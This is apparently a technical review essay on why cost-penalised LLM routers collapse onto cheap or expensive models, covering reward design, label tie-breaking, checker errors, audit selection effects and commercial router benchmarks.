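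When the researchers removed separate advantages, the number of calls spiked and the reward collapsed late in training. Removing the balance term made training unstable and lowered the reward. When they removed both the balance term and the term for the number of calls, calls and reward fell sharply in the later stages.

This last result is odd if the call term is a penalty, because removing a penalty on calls should not reduce them. The paper describes the term as a measure of routing efficiency but gives no formula for it. Removing the balance term may have caused the drop in calls, since that term rewards the router for using a variety of models.

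None of these runs tests a penalty on price. The call term counts a call to a small model the same as a call to a large one, and the balance term rewards calls to an underused model even if it is expensive. In a published transcript, the router sends Llama-3.1-70B a question about who introduced a geological principle, gets the right name, and then sends the same question to Mixtral-8x22B, another of the pool's largest models. The experiments are still relevant to cost because they show that a router can collapse when training mixes several rewards badly, even if none depends on price.

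### Did Router-R1 converge?

The two papers differ on how steadily Router-R1 learns. Zhang and colleagues report that it converges within 100 updates, with its reward rising and its policy entropy falling. *ReCal* reports that entropy kept swinging in its own run of Router-R1. Between updates 60 and 75, the router improved on Natural Questions but got worse on HotpotQA.

Both observations could be true. A reward averaged over two datasets can rise smoothly while scores improve on one and decline on the other. The runs may also have used different settings, since *ReCal* does not give the cost weight for its run. Router-R1 averaged 41.4% in that run, close to the published 41.6%, but its scores on individual datasets differed from the published ones by up to 9 points. It scored 41.2% on HotpotQA (published: 35.2%) and 33.4% on Natural Questions (published: 38.8%). Router-R1's balance between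 datasets therefore seems much less reproducible than its average.

*ReCal* reports a 6.7% relative improvement over Router-R1, but the rise from 41.4% to 48.1% is 6.7 percentage points, or about 16% in relative terms. This comparison is between two complete systems, so it is weaker evidence for any single feature than the tests of versions with parts removed.

Convergence also doesn't mean that training found a good policy. Entropy falls whether a router learns to choose well or settles on one model for everything, and a reward that favors cheaper models can rise in both cases.

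The convergence curves probably come from a run without a cost penalty, because Zhang and colleagues set alpha to zero unless they specify otherwise. The paper has no such curves for the routers trained at alphas of 0.7 and above. They may have become steadily cheaper and less accurate, or they may have learned to use large models and then abandoned them within a few updates. The second pattern would suggest a training failure that lower learning rates or earlier stopping might prevent.

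The same paper identifies formatting as another source of instability. Without the format reward, Router-R1 often produced meaningless text. Even with it, formatting errors caused brief drops in reward. Changing the cost weight would not fix these problems, because they concern the router's ability to write valid calls.

### The simple habits of xRouter

Qian and colleagues hoped xRouter would learn elaborate strategies, such as switching models after seeing an intermediate result or refining an answer with several models. Instead, it converged on what they call "disappointingly simple patterns", in which it analysed the query, picked a model and formatted the response.

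On some tasks the trained router spread its calls over as many as seven models, and its preferences varied by task, so it had not collapsed onto one model. Before training, the same language model sent more than 75% of its calls to GPT-5. Training made the choice of model more varied, while the sequence of steps stayed simple.

The researchers blame weak exploration. They think the router settles on a safe strategy that works reasonably well and rarely tries a riskier one that might work better. The sampling odds make this plausible. If a router chooses a strategy 1% of the time, only about 4% of groups of four attempts include it, and it gets a positive advantage only if it beats the others in its group. A strategy that needs several good decisions in a row is rarer still. This could also make it hard to reverse a move to cheap models, because a router that has almost stopped calling an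 expensive model gets few examples of it succeeding.

But Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the amount of exploration, and there are simpler ones. To limit delay and cost, they disabled simultaneous calls to several models and long chains of calls, which restricted some of the strategies they hoped to see. The cost penalty also discourages a second call when the first is likely to be enough, so a simple pattern may have been the best policy under that reward. A run with a lambda of zero and fewer restrictions would help separate these causes.

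The starting model also mattered. Qwen3-4B kept trying to solve problems by itself instead of calling other models. Qwen2.5-3B failed to learn routing, while Qwen2.5-7B succeeded. Qian and colleagues suggest that a router may need a minimum size. However, Router-R1 learned to route starting from the same Qwen2.5-3B model, so any minimum must depend on the tasks, the reward or the training method.

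For future systems, they propose showing the router examples of complex strategies before reinforcement learning begins, so that those strategies would appear often enough for training to compare them with simpler ones.

### Collapse under penalties on answer length

The closest comparison with detailed training records comes from penalties on the length of a model's reasoning. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 1,200 GRPO updates, with 16 attempts per problem. All the runs in the table gave a bonus for short correct answers, and some also made the reward for wrong answers depend on length. The original model got 88.8% right and used 5,553 tokens per problem.

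| Length weight for wrong answers | Accuracy after 400 updates | Accuracy after 800 | Accuracy after 1,200 | Tokens after 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8% | 67.8% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 82.8% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

After 400 updates, all five runs looked successful. The second run in the table had halved its token use and lost only one point of accuracy. It used the fewest tokens of the five, but its accuracy later fell to 59.6%. Router-R1 trained for at most 225 updates and ReCal for 150, so those runs may have been too short to show a similar decline. Updates in different systems are not equivalent, but a designer who trains a router for longer should not assume that an early saving is stable.

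Lee and colleagues conclude that length signals on wrong answers make collapse almost inevitable under GRPO, and that restricting them to right answers is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it. The runs in the table only weakly support the first claim. Four of the five collapsed, and the stable one was among the two with a weight of zero. If the weight had no effect, there would still be a 40% chance of the one stable run being in that pair. The researchers tested 11 configurations in all, and also report collapse under other rewards that penalise the length of wrong answers.

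Their explanation has two further problems. First, they argue that GRPO's division can produce explosive updates when a group's answers are all wrong and nearly equal in length, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, because the differences in the numerator also determine the standard deviation. The division can, however, give a difference of a few tokens as much effect as a difference of thousands. Second, their theory assumes that longer wrong answers receive lower rewards, but the formula they give for the runs with small weights gives them higher rewards. If they used that formula, pressure to shorten wrong answers can't have caused those collapses.

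The collapse of a run that rewarded only short right answers matters most for gated routers, since xRouter's reward has the same structure. *DRPO* (2025) illustrates one way such a collapse could happen. Without a length penalty, three right answers earn 1 each and three wrong ones earn 0. A penalty on right answers alone cuts their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The third answer's advantage then falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it even though it is correct.

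A negative advantage for a right answer can be appropriate. If the third answer came from an expensive model and the first two from a cheap one, the router should choose the cheap model more often, as long as that model succeeds often enough. The cheap model's failures would get even lower advantages, and the average over many attempts determines which model the router learns to choose. The router is more likely to learn the wrong choice when the cheap model succeeded in that group but usually fails, or when dividing by the standard deviation distorts the average.

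*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes testing several penalty strengths early in training and measuring how often the best possible answer, at the group's average length, would keep an advantage of at least zero. A router designer could run the same check with average cost in place of average length. It would protect typical right answers, but not the most expensive ones, which may be the only right answers to hard queries.

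Lee and colleagues instead reduce the length bonus automatically when accuracy falls. They report 62% fewer tokens on the same test, with accuracy close to the original model's. This method should transfer to routers fairly directly, because it needs only a running measure of accuracy. The exact point of collapse will differ, though, because a model can shorten its reasoning a few tokens at a time, while a router that changes models may cut its cost by a factor of ten in one step.

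### Collapse in the use of tools

A call to a software tool is more like a call to another model than a longer chain of reasoning is. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a uniform penalty on tool calls may discourage them even on queries that need them. Its method makes some attempts at each query without tools, so training can compare success with and without them. It then sets the penalty relative to the fewest calls used in any successful attempt.

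A router could use the cheapest successful attempt in the same way. If only the expensive model succeeded, its price would become the reference, and the correct answer would not be penalized for its cost. But with only four attempts, one lucky success by the cheap model would set the reference misleadingly low.

Tool use can also vanish when calls carry no penalty. *ParaVT* (2026) trained models to use tools when answering questions about videos. In an early GRPO run without special measures, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero by the seventh update. Adding a penalty for skipping tools kept the model calling them, but it still often used the wrong format. With the full method, average calls settled between 0.1 and 0.5 and formatting improved.

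The result depended on the starting model here too. Under the full method, Qwen3-VL continued to use tools in 14.4% of attempts, while Qwen2.5-VL made no tool calls in 520 updates. In xRouter, by contrast, the older Qwen2.5 family learned to call other models more readily than Qwen3. A router may therefore stop making calls because of its starting model or because valid calls are hard to write. Training the same router with a cost weight of zero would show whether the cost penalty was responsible.

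## What routers trained without reinforcement learning show about the causes

Many routers learn from a table of past results instead of by trial and error. Researchers run every model in the pool on thousands of queries, record which answers were right, and train the router to pick a model from the query alone. This training uses no advantage estimates, exploration or changing cost scale, yet some of these routers send nearly every query to the smallest model and others send nearly every query to the largest. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the only cause of these failures. Whether a router favors the smallest or largest model depends largely on how the training data treats queries that several models can answer.

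### Labels that name the cheapest adequate model

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) tested four Gemma 4 models, with about 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion parameters, on 51,689 queries from six benchmarks. An AI judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and the label for each query was the smallest model that scored 2. The study then trained three routers on 12,000 instruction-following queries from the Alpaca dataset. The smallest model was the label for 79.3% of these queries, and the largest for 4.2%.

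Two of the routers used simple features such as a query's length and punctuation, and chose the smallest model almost every time. The third, a small language model that read the query itself, also chose the smallest model with only a few exceptions. When the researchers replaced the features with random numbers or shuffled the labels, accuracy against the labels stayed at 79.3%.

Garg and Sagtani conclude that the imbalance in the labels caused the collapse. The random-number test also shows that the real features gave the router almost no useful information. A feature would make the largest model the more likely label only if it were about 19 times as common among queries labelled with that model as among those labelled with the smallest. Length and punctuation are far less informative than that. When the researchers gave rare labels more weight, the router used all four models. On average,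 it identified 31% of the queries belonging to each model, compared with 25% for random guessing, so better balance alone would not have produced a good router.

The collapse hurt accuracy on harder material. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the router got 54.1% right, 28 points below the largest model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it got 39.2%, 44 points below. For example, the router sent the smallest model a question about which supplement a five-day-old breastfed baby needs. That model answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly.

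Garg and Sagtani put the loss from collapse at 13 to 17 points, much less than either gap. The low end is the 13 points by which the judge understated the largest model's advantage on MMLU, and the high end adds an allowance for cut-off answers. The range therefore measures scoring error. They did not train a router on corrected labels, so it is unknown how much accuracy better labels would recover.

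A router can fail in this way even if its estimates are accurate on average. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives the example of a small model that is right 90% of the time, a large one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that cannot tell queries apart. If the router predicts that the small model has a 90% chance of success on every query, it is accurate on average but cannot pick out the tenth of queries that need the large model. To get 98% of answers right, it would have to send 89% of queries to the large model, which leaves almost no savings.

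### How a tie-breaking rule acts as a cost penalty

Training a router to imitate these labels, which name the cheapest model that answers each query correctly, can lower its accuracy a lot, even though the labels don't record how much cheaper that model is. Suppose a cheap model answers 60% of queries correctly, and an expensive model answers those and another 30%. The label is the cheap model for 60% of queries and the expensive one for 30%, and the rest have no label. A router that cannot tell the queries apart matches the most labels by always choosing the cheap model, which makes it 30 points less accurate than always choosing the expensive one. It would do this even if the expensive model cost only a fraction of a cent more.

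If ties went to the expensive model instead, it would be the label for 90% of queries, and the same router would always choose it. On Alpaca, the smallest model got full marks on 66.4% of queries, the largest on 72.5%, and at least one of the four on 86.6%. Among the queries that at least one model got full marks on, giving ties to the smallest model makes it the label for about 77%, while giving them to the largest would make it the label for about 84%. With features this weak, the tie-breaking rule would determine which model the router collapsed onto.

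*CodeRescue* (2026), which routes second attempts at failed programming tasks, also trains on the cheapest successful option, but it evaluates the router mainly by the number of tasks solved, because choosing a different successful option is not a real error. A designer can also avoid the problem by predicting each model's chance of success and then subtracting a weighted cost, as Experiential Labs' coding router does. In the example, such a router would choose the expensive model unless its weighted extra cost exceeded 30 points of accuracy.

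Luck can also bias labels towards cheap models. If three cheap models each have a 30% chance of answering a hard query, and their successes are independent, at least one will succeed 66% of the time. A label based on one attempt per model would then usually be a cheap model, even though each one fails 70% of the time. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) tested the effect of this randomness by training routers on 100 training sets, each built by drawing one of 25 observations for every pair of query and model. The routers varied in quality even though they had the same design and model pool. The paper recommends training on each model's average performance over repeated attempts.

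### When the quality score is wrong

A router's training also depends on how answers are graded. Garg and Sagtani compared their AI judge with exact match on the two benchmarks with answer keys. Exact match here means the model chose the right letter in a multiple-choice question.

| Benchmark and measure | Smallest model | Largest model | Advantage of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, AI judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
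| MMLU, exact match | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, AI judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, exact match | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

The judge understated the largest model's advantage on MMLU and overstated it on MedQA. The researchers suggest that the judge partly rewarded good reasoning and style, so a confidently written medical answer could get full marks even if it chose the wrong letter. The judge was also the same model as the 26-billion-parameter candidate, which may have biased its scores.

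Cut-off answers probably explain part of the MMLU disagreement. The researchers limited answers on that test to 256 tokens, and 65% reached the limit. The judge usually gave an unfinished answer 0 or 1, even if the model had already identified the right option. Exact match is also flawed, because the researchers left out answers from which their program could not extract a letter. These made up 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. Counting them as wrong would widen the gap on MMLU from 29 to 31 points.

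These scoring errors did not cause the collapse, although Garg and Sagtani connect the two. They trained the routers only on Alpaca, so errors on MMLU could not have affected the training labels. They also argue that when the judge marks down a correct answer from the largest model, the query gets the smallest model as its label, but under their own rule, a query that no model answers well enough gets no label. The errors would matter for a router trained on MMLU, since many queries that only the largest model could answer would drop out of its training data.

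### How a checker's errors make cheapness look free

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used for reinforcement learning. A false negative rejects a right answer, and a false positive accepts a wrong one. If these errors are equally common for every model,

measured accuracy = false-positive rate + (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) × true accuracy

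The bracket also multiplies the difference between two models, so any such errors shrink the expensive model's measured advantage while the cost of a call stays the same. The table applies this to the two models from the reward examples, which cost 0.1 and 0.6, under Router-R1's additive reward.

| Checker | Cheap model | Expensive model | Alpha at which the reward switches to the cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
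| No errors | 60% | 90% | 0.375 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers from both | 48% | 72% | 0.32 |
| Rejects 10% from the cheap model, 40% from the expensive one | 54% | 54% | 0 |

In the second row, the checker's errors have the same effect as a 25% higher cost weight. At an alpha of 0.35, the reward would favour the cheap model, but with an accurate checker it would favour the expensive one. In the third row, moving all queries to the cheap model lowers true accuracy from 90% to 60%. Neither the reward nor a test with the same checker would show this drop, so the move would appear to cut costs by 83% with no loss of accuracy.

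Gupta and Joshi find that random checker errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit may cause collapse. Random errors do more harm when the reward includes a cost term, because they weaken the quality term but not the cost term. A gated reward partly avoids this. If the checker rejects 20% of every model's right answers and accepts no wrong ones, each model's average gated reward falls by 20% and their ranking stays the same. A checker that rejects one model's right answers more often than the others' would still distort the router's choice.

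Evidence suggests that simple checkers do reject many right answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rule-based checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false negatives to ordinary wording in the answer or the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that false negatives become more common as the model being trained gets stronger, which would put expensive models at a disadvantage.

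That last problem affects Router-R1 less than it may seem. The 3-billion-parameter router writes the final answer itself, so exact match is applied to the router's wording rather than the larger model's. Training also rewards the router for writing short answers that match the references. The second row of the table therefore probably fits Router-R1 better than the third. If exact match rejected 20% of correct answers at every alpha, the 12-point accuracy loss measured in the Router-R1 experiments would correspond to a true loss of about 15 points.

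### Routers that overuse the most expensive model

*When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) documents the opposite failure in routers that predict a quality score for every model and then choose the highest-scoring one within a per-query budget. On RouterBench, the share of queries sent to GPT-4 approached 100% as the budget rose. A router that knew every result in advance and chose the cheapest model that gave the best answer would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. The routers also overused GPT-4 on the queries they had trained on, so unfamiliar queries were not the cause.

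No real router could match the perfect router, which benefits every time a cheap model gets an answer right by luck. EquiRouter, the researchers' improved router, still cost 89% as much as always using GPT-4 when it reached the same quality. The potential savings were therefore much smaller than the comparison with the perfect router suggests.

At first, Lai and Ye blamed ties. The two best models scored the same on 94.9% of RouterBench queries, so a tiny prediction error could decide which one the router chose. But errors equally likely in both directions would favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. A later version of the paper, retitled *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tests this. With purely random errors, the expensive model won about half of the comparisons. A small, constant bonus for stronger models raised its share to between 68% and 79%, depending on the benchmark. When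 the researchers assigned the same bonuses to models at random, the share returned to about half.

Trained routers contained such a bonus. The researchers split each predicted score into the model's average score and a part that varied with the query. One type of router ranked the expensive model higher in 97.6% of comparisons. The figure was 98.6% with the averages alone and 46.0% with the varying part alone. The router had learned which model was best overall, but little about which queries needed it.

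A router can fail this way even if its predictions about the expensive model are accurate. On an easy question, it might predict a 96% chance of success for GPT-4 and 94% for a cheap model. If both fit the budget, it picks GPT-4, because price affects only which models the budget allows. A slight cost penalty would reverse the choice, as it seems to have done in RIVET.

### Ties without prices

Ties can also reduce accuracy when price plays no part in the training. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, point out that a weak model can answer a query correctly by luck and look as good as a model that reliably answers similar queries. Their method groups similar queries and counts how many each model gets right in each group. A "hard" label gives all the credit for a query to the model with the highest count among those that answered it correctly, while a "soft" label divides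 the credit among them all.

With five models and seven benchmarks, a router trained on hard labels averaged 71.3%, and one trained on soft labels averaged 79.8%. Always using the best single model, which has 14 billion parameters, would have scored 77.2%. The hard-label router did about 6 points worse than that, even though it wasn't trained to save money. Lu and colleagues call this loss "routing collapse", although their router did not converge on one model.

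It is less clear that sharing the credit produced the improvement. The formula for soft labels applies an exponential function to the counts. If one model answered 80 queries in a group correctly and another answered 70, the first would receive more than 99.99% of the credit, so the soft label would be almost identical to a hard one. The researchers may have rescaled the counts without mentioning it. In addition, more than a third of the improvement comes from one programming benchmark, where accuracy rose from 46% to 69%.

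### What the training record leaves out

A live service normally has performance data only for the model it called, not for the others it could have called. *RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects routers that choose among seven open models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, measuring delay instead of price. With a full record, most routers trained on the fastest model that answered each query correctly. The partial record contained the result of only one randomly chosen model per query, and most routers trained only on the successes.

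| Router | Right answers, full record | Fastest correct model chosen, full record | Right answers, partial record | Fastest correct model chosen, partial record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (small neural network) | 52.0% | 38.2% | 83.6% | 14.6% |
| Hybrid-LLM | 47.9% | 36.0% | 66.9% | 19.5% |
| Avenger | 45.9% | 32.4% | 89.1% | 9.1% |
| Always the largest model | 89.1% | 9.1% | 89.1% | 9.1% |
| Always the smallest model | 33.2% | 26.6% | 33.2% | 26.6% |

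The full record made these routers faster but much less accurate. The MLP router's accuracy was 37 percentage points lower than that of the largest model alone. This resembles the failure Garg and Sagtani found, although these routers still used a mixture of models.

The partial record pushed them the other way, toward larger models. If every model is tried equally often and only successes are kept, each model's share of the labels is proportional to its accuracy. The largest model would be the label for about 27% of the remaining queries and the smallest for about 10%. The record doesn't show whether a faster model would also have been right, so Avenger, which ranks models within groups of similar queries, had to rank them by accuracy alone and always chose the largest.

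Several routers also settled on the largest model for tasks that take many steps, such as online shopping. Li and colleagues explain that this model was both the most accurate and the most efficient, because it planned better and needed fewer steps. On simulated household tasks, it typically took 18 steps, while a 20-billion-parameter model took 50.

The results only partly support this explanation. In a pool of three models, the largest had the highest accuracy, 68%, and the best combined score for accuracy and speed. But a router that used a mixture of models did better on both measures than always using the largest. It succeeded on 79% of tasks and chose the fastest successful model on 57%, compared with 39% for always using the largest. In a pool of six, the largest model was still the most accurate but had the longest typical delay, 16.4 seconds. One router in that test, which was trained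 with reinforcement learning, settled on the smallest model and succeeded on only 23% of tasks.

### What a cost penalty adds

Lai and Ye also tested two ways of including cost in training without reinforcement learning. The first subtracts a weighted cost from the quality score that the router learns to predict. The second trains the router to name the cheapest of the best models for each query, and weights each example in inverse proportion to that model's cost. If one model costs 20 times as much as another, a query that needs the more expensive model counts a twentieth as much in training. The table shows the highest quality score, out of 100, that each router reached on RouterBench at any budget.

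| Router | Trained on 40% of the data | Trained on 60% | Trained on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPRouter, no cost in its scores | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Cost subtracted from the score | 78.5 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Examples weighted against expensive models | 57.2 | 54.4 | 53.8 |

Subtracting cost lowered peak quality by 2 points with the least training data and had no visible effect with more. On a benchmark that includes images, the same method lost 2 and 7 points with the two smaller training sets and none with the largest. Weighting the examples lowered peak quality by more than 20 points on RouterBench, however much data the router had. This method gives queries that need an expensive model less influence in training. A router trained with a cost penalty can therefore still reach high quality if it learns which queries need an expensive model.

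Ties, lucky answers, faulty quality scores and poor information about queries can mislead any learned router, whether or not its training includes a price. Without a cost preference, the router often overspends or chooses the wrong specialist as a result. A cost preference, whether a penalty or a rule for breaking ties, makes an uncertain router favour cheap models. Two other problems come from the additive reward itself, which gives credit to wrong answers for being cheap and puts more effective weight on cost when the checker makes errors.

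Without a penalty, Router-R1 could have achieved its strong results even if it had not learned to tell easy questions from hard ones, because it could call a large model every time, as it did in the published transcripts. Once a penalty required it to make that distinction, any weakness in judging questions would start to lower its accuracy.

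## How cost-selected routers perform on new traffic and in live services

A router that meets its quality target in a test can miss it on new queries, even if the traffic has not changed. One reason is that operators tend to deploy the cheapest router that passes, which has often passed by luck. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, found that about a third of the routers chosen this way broke their service limits on fresh data. Among live services, commercial routers did poorly in a 2026 benchmark test, and ChatGPT's automatic model switching led to suspicions of cost-cutting, but the companies have published too little to show what part a cost penalty played.

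### Choosing the cheapest router that passes

Hu and colleagues modelled an operator with a fixed service contract. The contract caps the error rate on the queries the router answers. Because the router may decline queries, the contract also sets a minimum share that the router must answer. The researchers tried six contracts, combining error caps of 30%, 50% or 70% with minimum shares of 40% or 60%.

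The data came from stored results for 19 RouterBench task families, 12 of them subjects from MMLU. The researchers split each family at random 20 times. Each time, they used 20% of the queries to build the candidate routers, 20% to audit them and 60% to test the router the operator chose. The operator deployed the cheapest candidate that met both limits in the audit, or none if no candidate did.

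This rule led to a deployment in 91.82% of cases, and 32.22% of the deployed routers broke the contract on the test data. The average breach was 3.15 percentage points, and a tenth of the breaches were larger than about 7.4 points. In more than half of the failures, the router had an acceptable error rate but answered too few queries. Under the strictest contract, with an error cap of 30% and a minimum share of 60%, 652 of 1,236 deployments failed.

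### Why luck favours the cheapest candidate

Suppose the error cap is 30%, the audit contains 100 answered queries, and a cheap router has a true error rate of 32%. It should fail the audit, but it will pass about 37% of the time. If there are five such routers and their audit results are independent, at least one passes about 90% of the time. A router with a true error rate of 25% would usually pass too, but if it costs more, the operator will instead deploy a cheap one that passed by chance. In practice the effect is weaker, because routers audited on the same queries tend to have their error rates underestimated or overestimated together.

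Cheap candidates also tend to be close to the limits, because they save money by using weaker models or declining more queries. A small error in the audit is then enough to pass a candidate that should fail.

Hu and colleagues also tried choosing the router on one sample and checking it on another. The second check corrects for picking the candidate that got luckiest on the first sample, but the chosen router can still pass the check by luck. With this method, the operator deployed a router in 63.00% of cases, and 21.08% of those deployments failed. Some failures must also reflect chance in the test data, since a router whose true error rate is exactly at the cap would exceed it in about half of tests.

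Most of these routers followed preset rules based on query length or a confidence score, and none were trained with reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, the routers used results on similar queries to predict which of 11 models would suit a new one. The operator chose among 48 versions that differed in their cost preference and in how readily they declined queries. The cheapest passing version failed in 334 of 983 deployments.

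This selection effect differs from reward hacking because the routers' behaviour stays fixed and the error comes from trusting the most favourable estimate. The two problems can also occur together. A developer who trains routers at several cost weights and deploys the cheapest one that passes a test risks this selection effect even if the reward formula is sound.

### What a safety margin costs

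Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called MARC-P, which allows for chance variation in the audit results. It resamples the audit queries 1,000 times to measure how much each candidate's results vary, then makes pessimistic estimates of the candidate's error rate and the share of queries it answers. Both estimates must clear the contract's limits by 5 points. MARC-P then takes the qualifying candidates that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest of them and picks the one that clears the limits by the widest margin.

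The table compares it with simpler rules that require the ordinary audit results to clear both limits by a fixed margin. Costs are in the benchmark's own units and come from the experiments that minimised average cost.

| Rule | Cases with a deployment | Deployments that failed | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.82% | 32.22% | 0.44 |
| 5-point margin | 87.72% | 7.25% | 0.59 |
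| 10-point margin | 86.32% | 1.78% | 1.01 |
| 15-point margin | 82.74% | 0.38% | 1.46 |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% | 1.07 |

MARC-P nearly eliminated the failures, mostly by replacing the cheapest passing candidate with another router, which it did in 77% of cases. It deployed nothing in 14%. The routers it deployed cost about 2.4 times as much on average. An operator would pay this premium in every deployment, including the two-thirds in which the cheapest router would have met the contract. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a breach, which the study does not estimate.

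A fixed margin of 10 points did almost as well as MARC-P. In the cases where both rules deployed a router, the difference in cost was too small to be reliable. MARC-P's advantage is that it adjusts to the size of the audit. In a separate experiment, as the audit grew from 10% to 40% of the data, the share of all cases that ended in a failed deployment fell from 10.73% to 3.16% with a 5-point margin, and from 1.34% to 0.42% with MARC-P. With the largest audit, the 10-point margin had about the same rate as MARC-P, at 0.44%.

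MARC-P was less effective for routers that predicted performance from similar queries. It deployed a router in only 69% of cases, and 31 of those 828 deployments (3.7%) failed. No candidate qualified for deployment on Humanity's Last Exam or on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.

All of these figures come from random splits of the same data, so the new queries resembled the old ones. Live traffic can change, which would probably cause more failures. A limit on average errors can also hide failures in one group of queries. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives the example of a cheap model that is right on 99% of queries but wrong on every question about one type of drug interaction. The paper also shows how savings can shrink on real traffic. If an expensive model costs 25 times as much per token and receives 2% of queries, the bill should fall by a factor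 of about 17. But if those queries are hard and use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, it falls by a factor of only about 1.5.

### OrcaRouter's reward and its test results

The reward in *OrcaRouter* starts with answer quality, weighted at 1.0, and subtracts capped cost, weighted at 0.4, and capped delay, weighted at 0.3. It also subtracts 0.5 if a provider rejects the call because of too many requests, and 0.3 if the output has the wrong format. Without those last two deductions, a perfect answer that reaches both caps scores 0.3, while a worthless answer scores at most 0, even if it is free and instant. The default weights therefore never reward a cheap failure more than an expensive success, which Router-R1's reward can do.

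In a live service, the operator supplies the quality score, which may come from an automatic check, an AI judge or user feedback. The operator can let the router keep learning from the rewards of the models it calls, or freeze it.

Its developers tested a frozen version with ten models on RouterArena, a public benchmark of 8,400 queries. The router got 75.54% right at $1.00 per thousand queries. DeepSeek-chat was the best single choice by the benchmark's combined score for accuracy and cost, and always calling it got 70.27% right at $0.10 per thousand. Each extra right answer from the router therefore cost about 1.7 cents, which many businesses would pay.

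This is a respectable trade-off between cost and quality, but it shows little about the effect of the cost penalty because the developers did not compare the router with one trained at a cost weight of zero. It also doesn't show whether the router improves with use. Versions trained from scratch on only one model's result per query had combined scores between 69.8 and 70.7, about the same as DeepSeek-chat's 70.3. The submitted router, which was first trained on every model's results for a set of practice queries, scored 72.1.

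New traffic also brings new wording, and when the developers paraphrased the queries, the router chose a different model for 16.7% of them. Breaking near-ties in favour of the model with the better average reward in training cut this to 2.4% but lowered the combined score by about 0.9 points.

### Commercial routers against a random choice

The closest thing to a field study from 2026 is a test of six commercial routers, although it used benchmark questions and not real users' queries. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested the routers in 14 settings on 800 questions and compared each setting with a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 that cost the same as that setting.

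None of the routers beat the random mix. A mix costing $10 per thousand questions got 81.2% right, while the best router got 81.1%, and 13 of the 14 router settings cost more than $10. The mix did this well because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Some routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, but none of those beat a random mix of the models they did offer.

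Two of the products, Microsoft's Azure Model Router and Not Diamond, let the customer choose between quality and savings. The table shows their results and OrcaRouter's.

| Router and setting | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Compared with a random mix at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, quality | 79.3% | $52.09 | −2.2 points |
| Azure, balanced | 72.8% | $15.69 | −8.4 points |
| Not Diamond, quality | 77.2% | $27.41 | −4.1 points |
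| Not Diamond, cost | 72.5% | $22.91 | −8.8 points |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive | 71.0% | $29.23 | −10.5 points |

Switching Azure from its quality setting to its balanced setting cut cost by 70% and accuracy by 6.5 points, which some operators might accept. A similar switch in Not Diamond cut cost by only 16% and accuracy by 4.7 points. Both products' cheaper settings fell further behind the random mix, so customers lost more accuracy than the saving required. These comparisons come closer than most public evidence to showing the effect of a cost preference in a commercial product, but neither company publishes its formula, and a setting may change more than one number in it.

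OrcaRouter's poor result is hard to reconcile with its developers' test. Wang and colleagues used a much larger pool of 187 models and sent the router 1,000 practice questions, or about five per model. They do not mention sending back grades for the answers, so the router may have had little to learn from. It spread the questions over 96 models, with almost no connection between the type of question and the model it chose.

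Wang and colleagues blame the model pools more than the routing rules, because most pools contain many models that are no better than cheaper alternatives. They also criticise the usual objective of accuracy minus weighted cost. Because longer answers cost more, this objective favours using the expensive model on questions with short answers, which tend to be easier.

One test started with a weak model, gpt-oss-20b, and gave a fifth of the questions to Opus 5. When Opus got the questions with the shortest answers, accuracy was 59.5% and the cost was $1.03 per thousand questions. Giving it the hardest fifth instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 points and cost more than 60 times as much. In five of the 14 commercial settings, the router tended to send questions with shorter answers to more expensive models.

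An operator who counts every right answer equally should prefer the cheaper arrangement. Wang and colleagues argue that users would want the stronger model to attempt hard questions, even ones it will probably get wrong, but acknowledge that this is a judgement. They propose charging each model its average cost regardless of answer length. That would remove the incentive to avoid long answers, but the operator would still pay for them.

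### ChatGPT's router from launch to late 2026

The best-known live router was part of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to the GPT-5 system card, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. The system card mentions no cost term, but it does describe a separate rule that sent users to smaller versions of the models once they reached a usage limit.

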